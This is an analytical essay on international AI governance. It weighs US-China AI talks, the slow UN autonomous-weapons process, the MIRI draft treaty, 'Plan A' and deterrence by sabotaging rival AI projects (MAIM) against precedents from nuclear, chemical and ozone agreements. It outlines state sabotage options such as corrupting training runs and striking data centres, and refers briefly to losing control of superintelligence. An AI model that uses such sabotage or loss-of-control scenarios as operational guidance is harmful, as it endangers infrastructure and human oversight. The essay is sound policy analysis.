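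Negotiators apparently meant to settle these questions in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that there was too little time for specifics in September. It predicts that the next round will cover what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't. The White House had promised this round "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, still described the round as scheduled for that month, so any results probably came in the last week of November or later.

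Trump and Xi had meanwhile met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement about military decisions, only Xi's general call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

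The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

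In seven months, the two governments agreed to talk, held talks, and agreed to set up a channel. That pace is respectable compared with the agreements in the table, and it is about as long as it took to get from the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline agreement. But nothing they had announced by late November would limit training runs or allow inspections. People who expect crisis bargaining can fairly reply that they never predicted much progress before a crisis, but they are then relying on a future crisis to produce the cooperation that is missing now.

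### Thirteen years to begin drafting

Talks among many countries have gone more slowly. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, decided to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They have been meeting in Geneva since 2014. In March 2026 the chair of the talks warned, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

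On 21 November 2026 the parties finally told a group of experts to draft an international instrument. The group has 2027 and 2028 to write it, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to block a mandate for a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to negotiating one.

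The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called for governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026, as delegates recalled in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, but drafting will begin after that deadline. Negotiators may then meet for only fifteen days a year, under the schedule that a Peruvian ambassador proposed in October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). If governments sign a binding text at the end of 2028 and ratification takes the median 20 months, it will enter into force almost 17 years after they decided to discuss the subject.

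This record is poor, but it reflects the difficulty of reaching consensus among 128 governments more than anything specific to AI. The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A would both avoid that kind of forum at first, but they would still need the United States, which was among the countries that opposed a mandate for a binding treaty in Geneva.

### How far AI moves during a ratification

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold during a median ratification period of 20 months, and more than 150-fold in the four years and three months the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. The trend covers only software and may not continue, but the systems negotiators had in mind when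 they signed a treaty would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

The same delay would weaken a compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if governments signed a treaty with the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could do with that amount after 20 months what had required 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. To keep the same systems out of reach, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP after 20 months and about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and three months. The latter is close to the level at which the MIRI draft agreement only begins to monitor training.

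States could avoid much of this delay by applying the treaty provisionally from the day they sign, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. The legal limits would then apply at once, but this would not shorten the two to five years that MIRI expects engineers to need for built-in monitoring. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving at the same rate, it would fall by a factor of 8 to 180 before the monitoring was ready.

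## Does deterrence by sabotage need less coordination than a treaty?

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty that governments would have to draft and ratify. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025 and argued that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another, whether or not they adopt MAIM as a policy.

### The case for MAIM

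According to the argument for deterrence by sabotage, a country that alone had superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that could defeat all other countries, perhaps by neutralising their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Other governments would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and try to disable it before it succeeded.

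States would also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful country could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on the rival project and then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile or drone strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to back down at each step.

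Wildeford and Delaney say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, if the United States is ahead, this argument requires China to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer a slower AI programme to the risk of war with China. They also object that the proposal mixes a forecast of what governments will do with advice about what they should do. One defender replied under their article that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now, and that the advice is to keep them that way.

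How much coordination MAIM needs depends largely on this distinction. A government can spy on a rival and prepare to attack it without anyone's agreement. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which projects are unacceptable, explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify what they are doing. AI 2040: Plan A goes further by deliberately placing new data centres within the rival's reach.

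### What nuclear rivals had in common

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other through mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack because it had second-strike forces, which were nuclear weapons kept on submarines the enemy could not find, in hardened silos, and on bombers ready to take off. Satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch and radar could track the incoming warheads, which gave leaders up to half an hour's warning of an attack by land-based missiles.

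MAIM would need the same kinds of shared understanding, but each would be harder to achieve:

| What rivals must share | Under MAD | Under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised red line | A nuclear attack | An AI project that could give one country dominance |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect launches | Spies judge how far a rival's research has progressed |
| Confidence that the response works | Surviving weapons can devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
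| Restraint | Neither country attacks first | The country that suffers sabotage limits its retaliation |

MAD relies on the threat of punishing an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to prevent a rival from gaining a capability. Under MAD, a president with missiles safely at sea could wait to find out whether a warning was false, but under MAIM, a president who waits for proof may find that the rival has already succeeded.

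Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In the Cold War, he writes, neither side could gain by striking first, so leaders had reason to be patient. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to work like MAD. They say it relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating for an attack, so it does not require weapons that can survive a first strike. They add that it can work even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since a government that expects sabotage may be deterred whoever is responsible.

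That is a good answer to part of Wildeford and Delaney's critique that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and clear attribution. But it makes the remaining requirements more important, because a government that has to act early needs better information than one that can wait.

### Twenty-three years to accept vulnerability

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, but it and the United States did not formally accept that each would remain vulnerable to destruction by the other until 1972, when the ABM Treaty limited their missile defences. In those 23 years they went through crises over Korea, Taiwan, Berlin and Cuba, and the Cuban crisis came close to nuclear war. Even after 1972 they kept looking for ways to escape this vulnerability. President Reagan announced a programme to build a missile shield in 1983, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

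Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the usual example of restraint without promises, but it came to rely partly on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and took two and a half years to negotiate. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement to limit the defences of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

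Mazarr, by contrast, recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the industry more resilient. This is sensible advice for a country that fears attack, but if the United States followed it thoroughly, China could no longer stop an American bid for superintelligence, and MAIM would no longer work.

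Governments could not leave AI projects unprotected, because terrorists and criminals might steal the systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that security would have to be strong enough to keep such groups out but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Two countries would probably struggle to maintain that balance for long without talking to each other about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, governments could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

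### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. This is a closer precedent than MAD, because governments have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes several times to stop them from getting the bomb.

| Attack | Target | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but expanded a secret programme |
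| Israel, September 2007 | Reactor in eastern Syria | Syria never rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm, about 2009–10 | Enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years |
| Israel and the United States, June 2025 | Iran's main nuclear sites | About six months' delay, by US estimates |
| The United States and Israel, from February 2026 | Mainly conventional military targets in Iran | No further delay by May 2026, by US estimates |

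The Syrian raid was the clearest success. Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped build, and Syria had no other known route to a bomb. Israel waited more than ten years to publicly admit responsibility, which made it easier for President Assad to avoid retaliating. Defenders of MAIM could fairly cite this as evidence that covert or unacknowledged attacks need not lead to war.

The raid on Osirak is harder to judge. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating, but Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

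The Stuxnet worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges by changing how fast they spun. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single researcher, notes that the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines. The essay argues that cyberattacks on AI chips would probably have similarly limited results, because many organisations run different kinds of chips in different places and could switch them off once they noticed an attack.

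In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. President Trump said the American strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme, but an early US intelligence report put the setback at only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025). American agencies later settled on a somewhat longer delay. Before the strikes, they thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it chose to. Afterwards, they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Two months into the war that began in February 2026, the estimate had not changed. Iran may have lost more than these figures show, because Israel also killed some of its leading nuclear scientists.

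If each successful attack on an AI project delayed it by six months, rivals would need six to hold it back for three years, and 22 to hold it back for the 11 years between the deal and superintelligence in Plan A. At a 95 percent success rate, the chance that every attack worked would be 74 percent for six attacks and 32 percent for 22. The attackers could try again after a failure if they noticed it in time. MAIM therefore looks much better as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent solution. Hendrycks and Khoja present it as a temporary measure until governments have something they can verify.

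None of these countries had nuclear weapons when another country attacked its programme. The United States considered striking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did so. No country has preventively attacked the nuclear programme of a major nuclear power. Ukraine came closest in June 2025, when its drones destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable Russian long-range bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, so a serious attack on a nuclear power evidently need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and Russia still had more than enough other weapons to deter anyone.

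MAIM would require the United States and China each to believe that the other would attack its most valuable industry in peacetime. The precedents show that strong countries are willing to do this to weaker ones, but they offer much less evidence about two countries that could destroy each other.

### What happened to inspections in Iran

The attacks on Iran also made its programme much harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

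The IAEA has also been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Inspectors have since visited only one Iranian site, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss further inspections while the American president threatens to attack again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

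A government that lost a data centre to a rival's missiles would similarly have reason to expel foreign inspectors and hide its next project. The first attack under MAIM could therefore leave the attacker less able to judge whether it needed a second. The attacker would still have spies and satellites, and a large data centre is much easier to find than a few hundred kilograms of uranium. But Iran has been moving its work deeper underground. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran began building a replacement inside nearby Pickaxe Mountain. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike that site, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

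Iran also carried out the first known military strikes on commercial cloud data centres. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, according to Fortune (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Iran probably did not know whether enemy armed forces used the buildings. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists, and they can move customers' work elsewhere. After the attacks, Amazon advised its customers to move their work.

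These strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to hit. They also suggest that a government would struggle to tell which building housed a dangerous project, and that the project's owner might move the work before a second attack. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's website because it needs thousands of closely connected chips. But a company with several large sites could probably resume the run at another site from a saved copy.

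By May, Iran had also cut off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about 20 percent of the world's oil supplies. China could do far more damage than Iran, so American leaders would have to expect much worse if they attacked Chinese data centres.

### Can rivals agree on a red line?

Several critics object that MAIM has no clear trigger. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government could cross a vague line in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a definite line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

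The reply shows that a red line need not be precise, but its example is a poor match for AI. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid. But AI systems already write much of the code at some AI companies, and an outsider could easily miss the point at which they took over the rest of the research.

A government might also have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. That may be true with today's chips, but the AI Futures Project's figures imply that the recursion would take only about two weeks by 2033 if Plan A let the stock of compute grow a hundredfold. The red line would then have to move to an earlier stage of development, which Hendrycks and Khoja accept might be necessary.

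### Could governments see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to watching a rival's AI programme. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are harder to see and may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and several companies working at many sites are harder to watch than one national project. Finally, spies who monitor a rival's research may also steal it, so the rival has good reason to keep them out.

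Arnold worries that a government may miss a rival's real bid for superintelligence and lose everything, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid and start a war. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid. If its rival's analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising the bid and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, they will flag on average 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

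Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments might attack each other's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But their argument that MAIM reduces the danger relies on its transparency and verification measures, which require cooperation.

The threat of sabotage is supposed to help governments obtain that cooperation. *Refining MAIM* objects that the argument is circular. A government would demand inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it could not tell which project was dangerous. It would have to threaten something it could already see, such as every large data centre or even targets unrelated to AI. The essay argues instead for red lines around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor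 but would also prevent some useful AI development, which brings MAIM closer to the MIRI draft agreement.

### Would the threat be enough?

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either country could carry out a threat of sabotage. Mazarr said neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to weak security and fragile supply chains, which make it plausible that a country could delay a rival's project by other means. But the RAND researchers also objected that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead.

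Suppose a government gains G if its bid succeeds and loses L if sabotage stops it, and sabotage has a probability s of succeeding. The bid is worthwhile when (1 − s)G is greater than sL, so the threat of sabotage deters only if s is greater than G/(G + L). If the government would lose only data centres worth a tenth of the potential gain, sabotage needs a better than 91 percent chance of success. If it would also face a war that did as much harm as the gain was worth, 50 percent is enough. The less reliable sabotage is, the more MAIM depends on the threat of a wider war.

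Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored demands for talks and moved its work into bunkers, other governments would at least learn that it was hostile. These are real benefits, but rivals merely slowing each other down would not produce the stability that the comparison with MAD suggests. *Refining MAIM* reports that players in AI war games commonly reached this outcome, in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going. War games are weak evidence, but nobody has experience of a real contest like this.

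The most serious objection in the RAND critique is that constant readiness to attack could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. Governments might eventually accept that view, but at present they regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. A mistake while their views are changing could be catastrophic.

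The pressure to attack would depend on what leaders think superintelligence can do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, which could use decoys, move its weapons and keep their controls off computer networks. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small, uneven advances, so no single moment would offer a chance of domination. If they are right, a country that fell behind could safely wait. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who wrongly expected a rival to disarm the country might still attack.

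### Threats as a route to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that deterrence could lead to a treaty. Governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. MAIM would give them ways to do both. It would also give them a reason to exchange information, since a country that could prove its data centres were harmless would be less likely to have them sabotaged. Inspections and chip-tracking devices could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

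Threats of sabotage may be more useful for starting negotiations than actual sabotage would be for enforcing the resulting agreements. The record gives this some support. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, and Iran accepted the 2015 nuclear deal after years of sanctions and threats of force. In both cases the threatening countries offered a way to avoid an attack and had not yet openly bombed the programme. Iran now treats further threats as a reason to refuse inspections.

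In its simplest form, MAIM needs less coordination than a treaty because each government can rely on its own spies and weapons. That form is also the most likely to lead to war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement", which would require the US and China to settle many of the questions a treaty would. The MIRI draft agreement also permits force against violators, but its members would first agree on rules and inspections. Under MAIM, governments would start with threats and hope to negotiate rules before anyone carried them out.

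## Which assumed steps have no precedent, and how much does that count against a plan?

MAIM has only a partial precedent in past attacks on the nuclear programmes of weaker countries. The other plans depend on several steps with partial precedents and a few that no government has taken.

Scher and colleagues list precedents for almost every article of the MIRI draft agreement. They think a precedent shows that governments can adopt a mechanism, but not that the mechanism would work for AI. In his 2025 talk, Scher said governments had done these things before "to some extent", and he warned his audience not to think of the treaty as normal. The table sorts the plans' main steps by the extent to which governments have done them before.

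| Record | Step | Closest case | What that case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done before | Declare sites and admit foreign inspectors (MIRI, Plan A) | START I; IAEA safeguards | Inspectors checked objects and materials, not computations |
| Done before | Watch the factories that make the product (MIRI, Plan A) | American monitors at a Soviet missile factory | Chips are easier to smuggle |
| Done before | Set a limit below what states already have (MIRI) | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships are easier to count |
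| Done before | Refuse equipment to outsiders (MIRI) | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Some outsiders built bombs anyway |
| Done in part | Ban a capability before anyone has it (*A Narrow Path*, MIRI) | Treaties on outer space and blinding lasers | They restrict where or how states use weapons, not whether anyone may build them |
| Done in part | Restrict civilian research worldwide (MIRI) | US nuclear secrecy law; the Asilomar conference | The law binds one country, and the Asilomar rules were voluntary |
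| Done in part | Halt a profitable industry in the leading states (*A Narrow Path*, MIRI) | CFCs; the British slave trade | CFCs had substitutes, and the slave trade took decades to end |
| Done in part | Sabotage a rival's project (MAIM) | Attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran | None of the targets had nuclear weapons |
| Never done | Find nearly every unit of a product already sold (MIRI, Plan A) | Australia's gun buyback | It covered one country, and nobody could count the guns that people kept |
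| Never done | Keep lowering a limit just to hold a danger constant (MIRI) | Tightening of the Montreal Protocol | A tonne of CFCs never became more harmful |
| Never done | Give up the banned capability before leaving a treaty (MIRI) | Notice periods in arms treaties | Departing states kept what they had |
| Never done | Put one's own key industry within a rival's reach (Plan A) | ABM Treaty | It limited defences but moved nothing closer to the enemy |
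| Never done | Let an AI system veto a nuclear launch (Plan A) | American missiles in Britain around 1960, which needed both governments' consent | An allied government held the second key |

The top rows of the table cover more of the plans than critics sometimes acknowledge. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Putting inspectors and cameras in privately owned data centres would extend an old practice to a new kind of site.

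### Banning something before it exists

A ban on superintelligence would have to come before anyone builds it. Governments have agreed to a few such preemptive bans. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets its main members inspect one another's stations at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Both treaties have largely held, although the Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to travel through part of an orbit, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

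Scher and colleagues' own example is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids members to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone. Prototypes existed by then, but no army relied on them. Scher and colleagues accept that the protocol does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Their own draft goes further and also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because a superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it existed and nobody knows how close to one a developer can safely come.

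The states that accepted these bans gave up little. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep warheads out of orbit, but they could already hit each other's cities with ground-based missiles, and they kept their rockets and warheads. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading states to give up much more, at least while their leaders expect to benefit from building it.

Human cloning is a closer match in one respect, because dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning altogether. There is no credible report that anyone has cloned a person. But governments failed to agree on a worldwide treaty and settled in 2005 for a non-binding UN declaration. The related restraint on editing human embryos failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. One small team was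 enough to break the restraint, and the public learned of it only after the births.

### Restricting civilian research

The MIRI draft agreement would stop certain kinds of AI research everywhere, including research that companies and universities now do openly. The earliest attempt at something similar came in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A leading group in Paris refused and published its results. American journals later did hold papers back, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission was missing from them and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

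Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Katja Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. In another, Toby Ord draws a harsher lesson from Soviet spying on the wartime American bomb project. He argues that key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind even if security were as strict as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory.

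Wartime secrecy also had a different purpose from MIRI's ban. American officials wanted to hide discoveries from other countries while their own scientists kept making them. MIRI's draft agreement would stop everyone from making the discoveries it covers, including the governments enforcing the ban.

The strictest peacetime law, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it, unless the government releases it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before a higher court could rule, so nobody knows whether the law is constitutional. Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because laws like this exist.

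Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the US government regulated encryption software as a weapon, and Scher and colleagues cite this as an example of control over research. But strong encryption programs had been circulating on the internet for years by then. AI is more like encryption than bomb design, since it consists largely of mathematics and code and has many lawful customers.

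Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and adopted voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms, which prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Asilomar is a good precedent for quick agreement among experts, but the biologists wanted rules that would let most of the research continue. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and Scher notes that people often mistake this for a pause on the research itself.

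The chemical and biological weapons conventions forbid research worldwide only if its purpose is to make weapons, so a scientist may work with a microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. MIRI's ban would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, whatever its purpose. I know of no treaty that restricts a civilian science in this way.

Compliance would also be hard to check. According to Scher, verification looks most difficult for the research ban and the search for small data centres. Paying scientists to do peaceful research has worked elsewhere. After the Soviet Union broke up, the International Science and Technology Center did this for former weapons scientists, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Governments could do the same for AI researchers, though they would have to compete with much higher salaries than post-Soviet laboratories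 paid.

### Finding chips that companies have already sold

No government has found nearly every unit of a product after private buyers had received it, and the MIRI draft agreement would require all its members to do so at once. The stockpiles that inspectors counted under the Chemical Weapons Convention belonged to governments, and the Montreal Protocol let households keep the refrigerators they had. Australia bought back about 650,000 newly prohibited guns in roughly a year after a mass shooting in 1996, but nobody knew how many such guns there had been.

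Chips are easier to find than guns because most of them sit in a small number of very large buildings. A schedule in an appendix to the MIRI draft agreement shows how quickly the difficulty grows for the rest:

| Clusters larger than | When authorities would have them under monitoring |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Day 10 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | Day 100 |
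| 16 H100-equivalents | Within about two years |

This schedule conflicts with the agreement, which requires members to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. Scher and colleagues therefore seem to expect that many members will miss the deadline for the smallest clusters. That may be harmless in the first year, when a cluster of 50 chips cannot do much, but if most members are in breach from the fifth month, it would be harder to tell cheating from ordinary delay.

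Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that traders had already smuggled between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Plan A allows for missing 1.5 percent of existing chips, which would be 225,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents in existence in January 2026. The smuggled chips alone could amount to between about half of that allowance and more than four times as much. Chinese police could find many of them if the Chinese government wanted them to, but American auditors working from sales records would have little information for finding them.

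### Halting a profitable industry

The ozone agreement closed down an industry, but the industry was small and substitutes were expected. Scher adds that an AI agreement would be harder because private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Another reason is that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, so limiting the danger also limits the benefits.

Britain's abolition of its slave trade is a better test of whether a leading state will give up a large and profitable business. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, after British ships had for decades carried more enslaved Africans than any other country's. Britain then used treaties, payments and its navy to press other countries to stop. This somewhat resembles Kokotajlo's revised proposal that the United States act first. But the Atlantic slave trade did not end until the 1860s, and moral conviction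 drove the British campaign more than fear for Britain's safety did.

The Washington Naval Treaty may be the closest precedent among rivals. In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships and to stop building most new ones for ten years. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. It worked for a while, but it limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

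### A compute limit that erodes

A compute threshold has a similar gap because it counts operations but not how well developers use them. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image recognition system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Language models have improved faster. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. It puts results from many tests on one scale, which allows comparison of models that had never been run on the same test.

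The next table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The MIRI draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and does not monitor those below 10²². The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from inspection under the draft, would need to train the same capability five years from now.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after 5 years | Drops below the ban | Drops below monitoring | Time on 16 H100s after 5 years |
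|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–19) | 7 × 10²⁴ | After 9 years | After 18 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | After 4.2 years | After 8.4 years | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | After 2.6 years | After 5.1 years | 9 days |

At the sixfold rate, by 2032 a lawful owner of 16 chips could train in about nine days a model that takes a major AI company 10²⁶ operations to train now. This calculation probably overstates the danger somewhat, since some improvements work only on large numbers of chips. Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a truly dangerous model. But a fixed limit would clearly weaken over time, and one that looks strict at signing could become almost irrelevant within one American presidency.

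This is why the MIRI draft agreement bans research as well as large training runs. If algorithms improved anyway, the technical body would test models trained below the limit to see whether developers were getting more out of each operation. In an urgent case its director could lower the limit at once, whereas changes under the Montreal Protocol take six months. The new limit would last for 30 days, and the United States and China would both have to approve keeping it longer. Lowering the limit would stop helping, though, once a dangerous run could fit on hardware that nobody tracks. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try.

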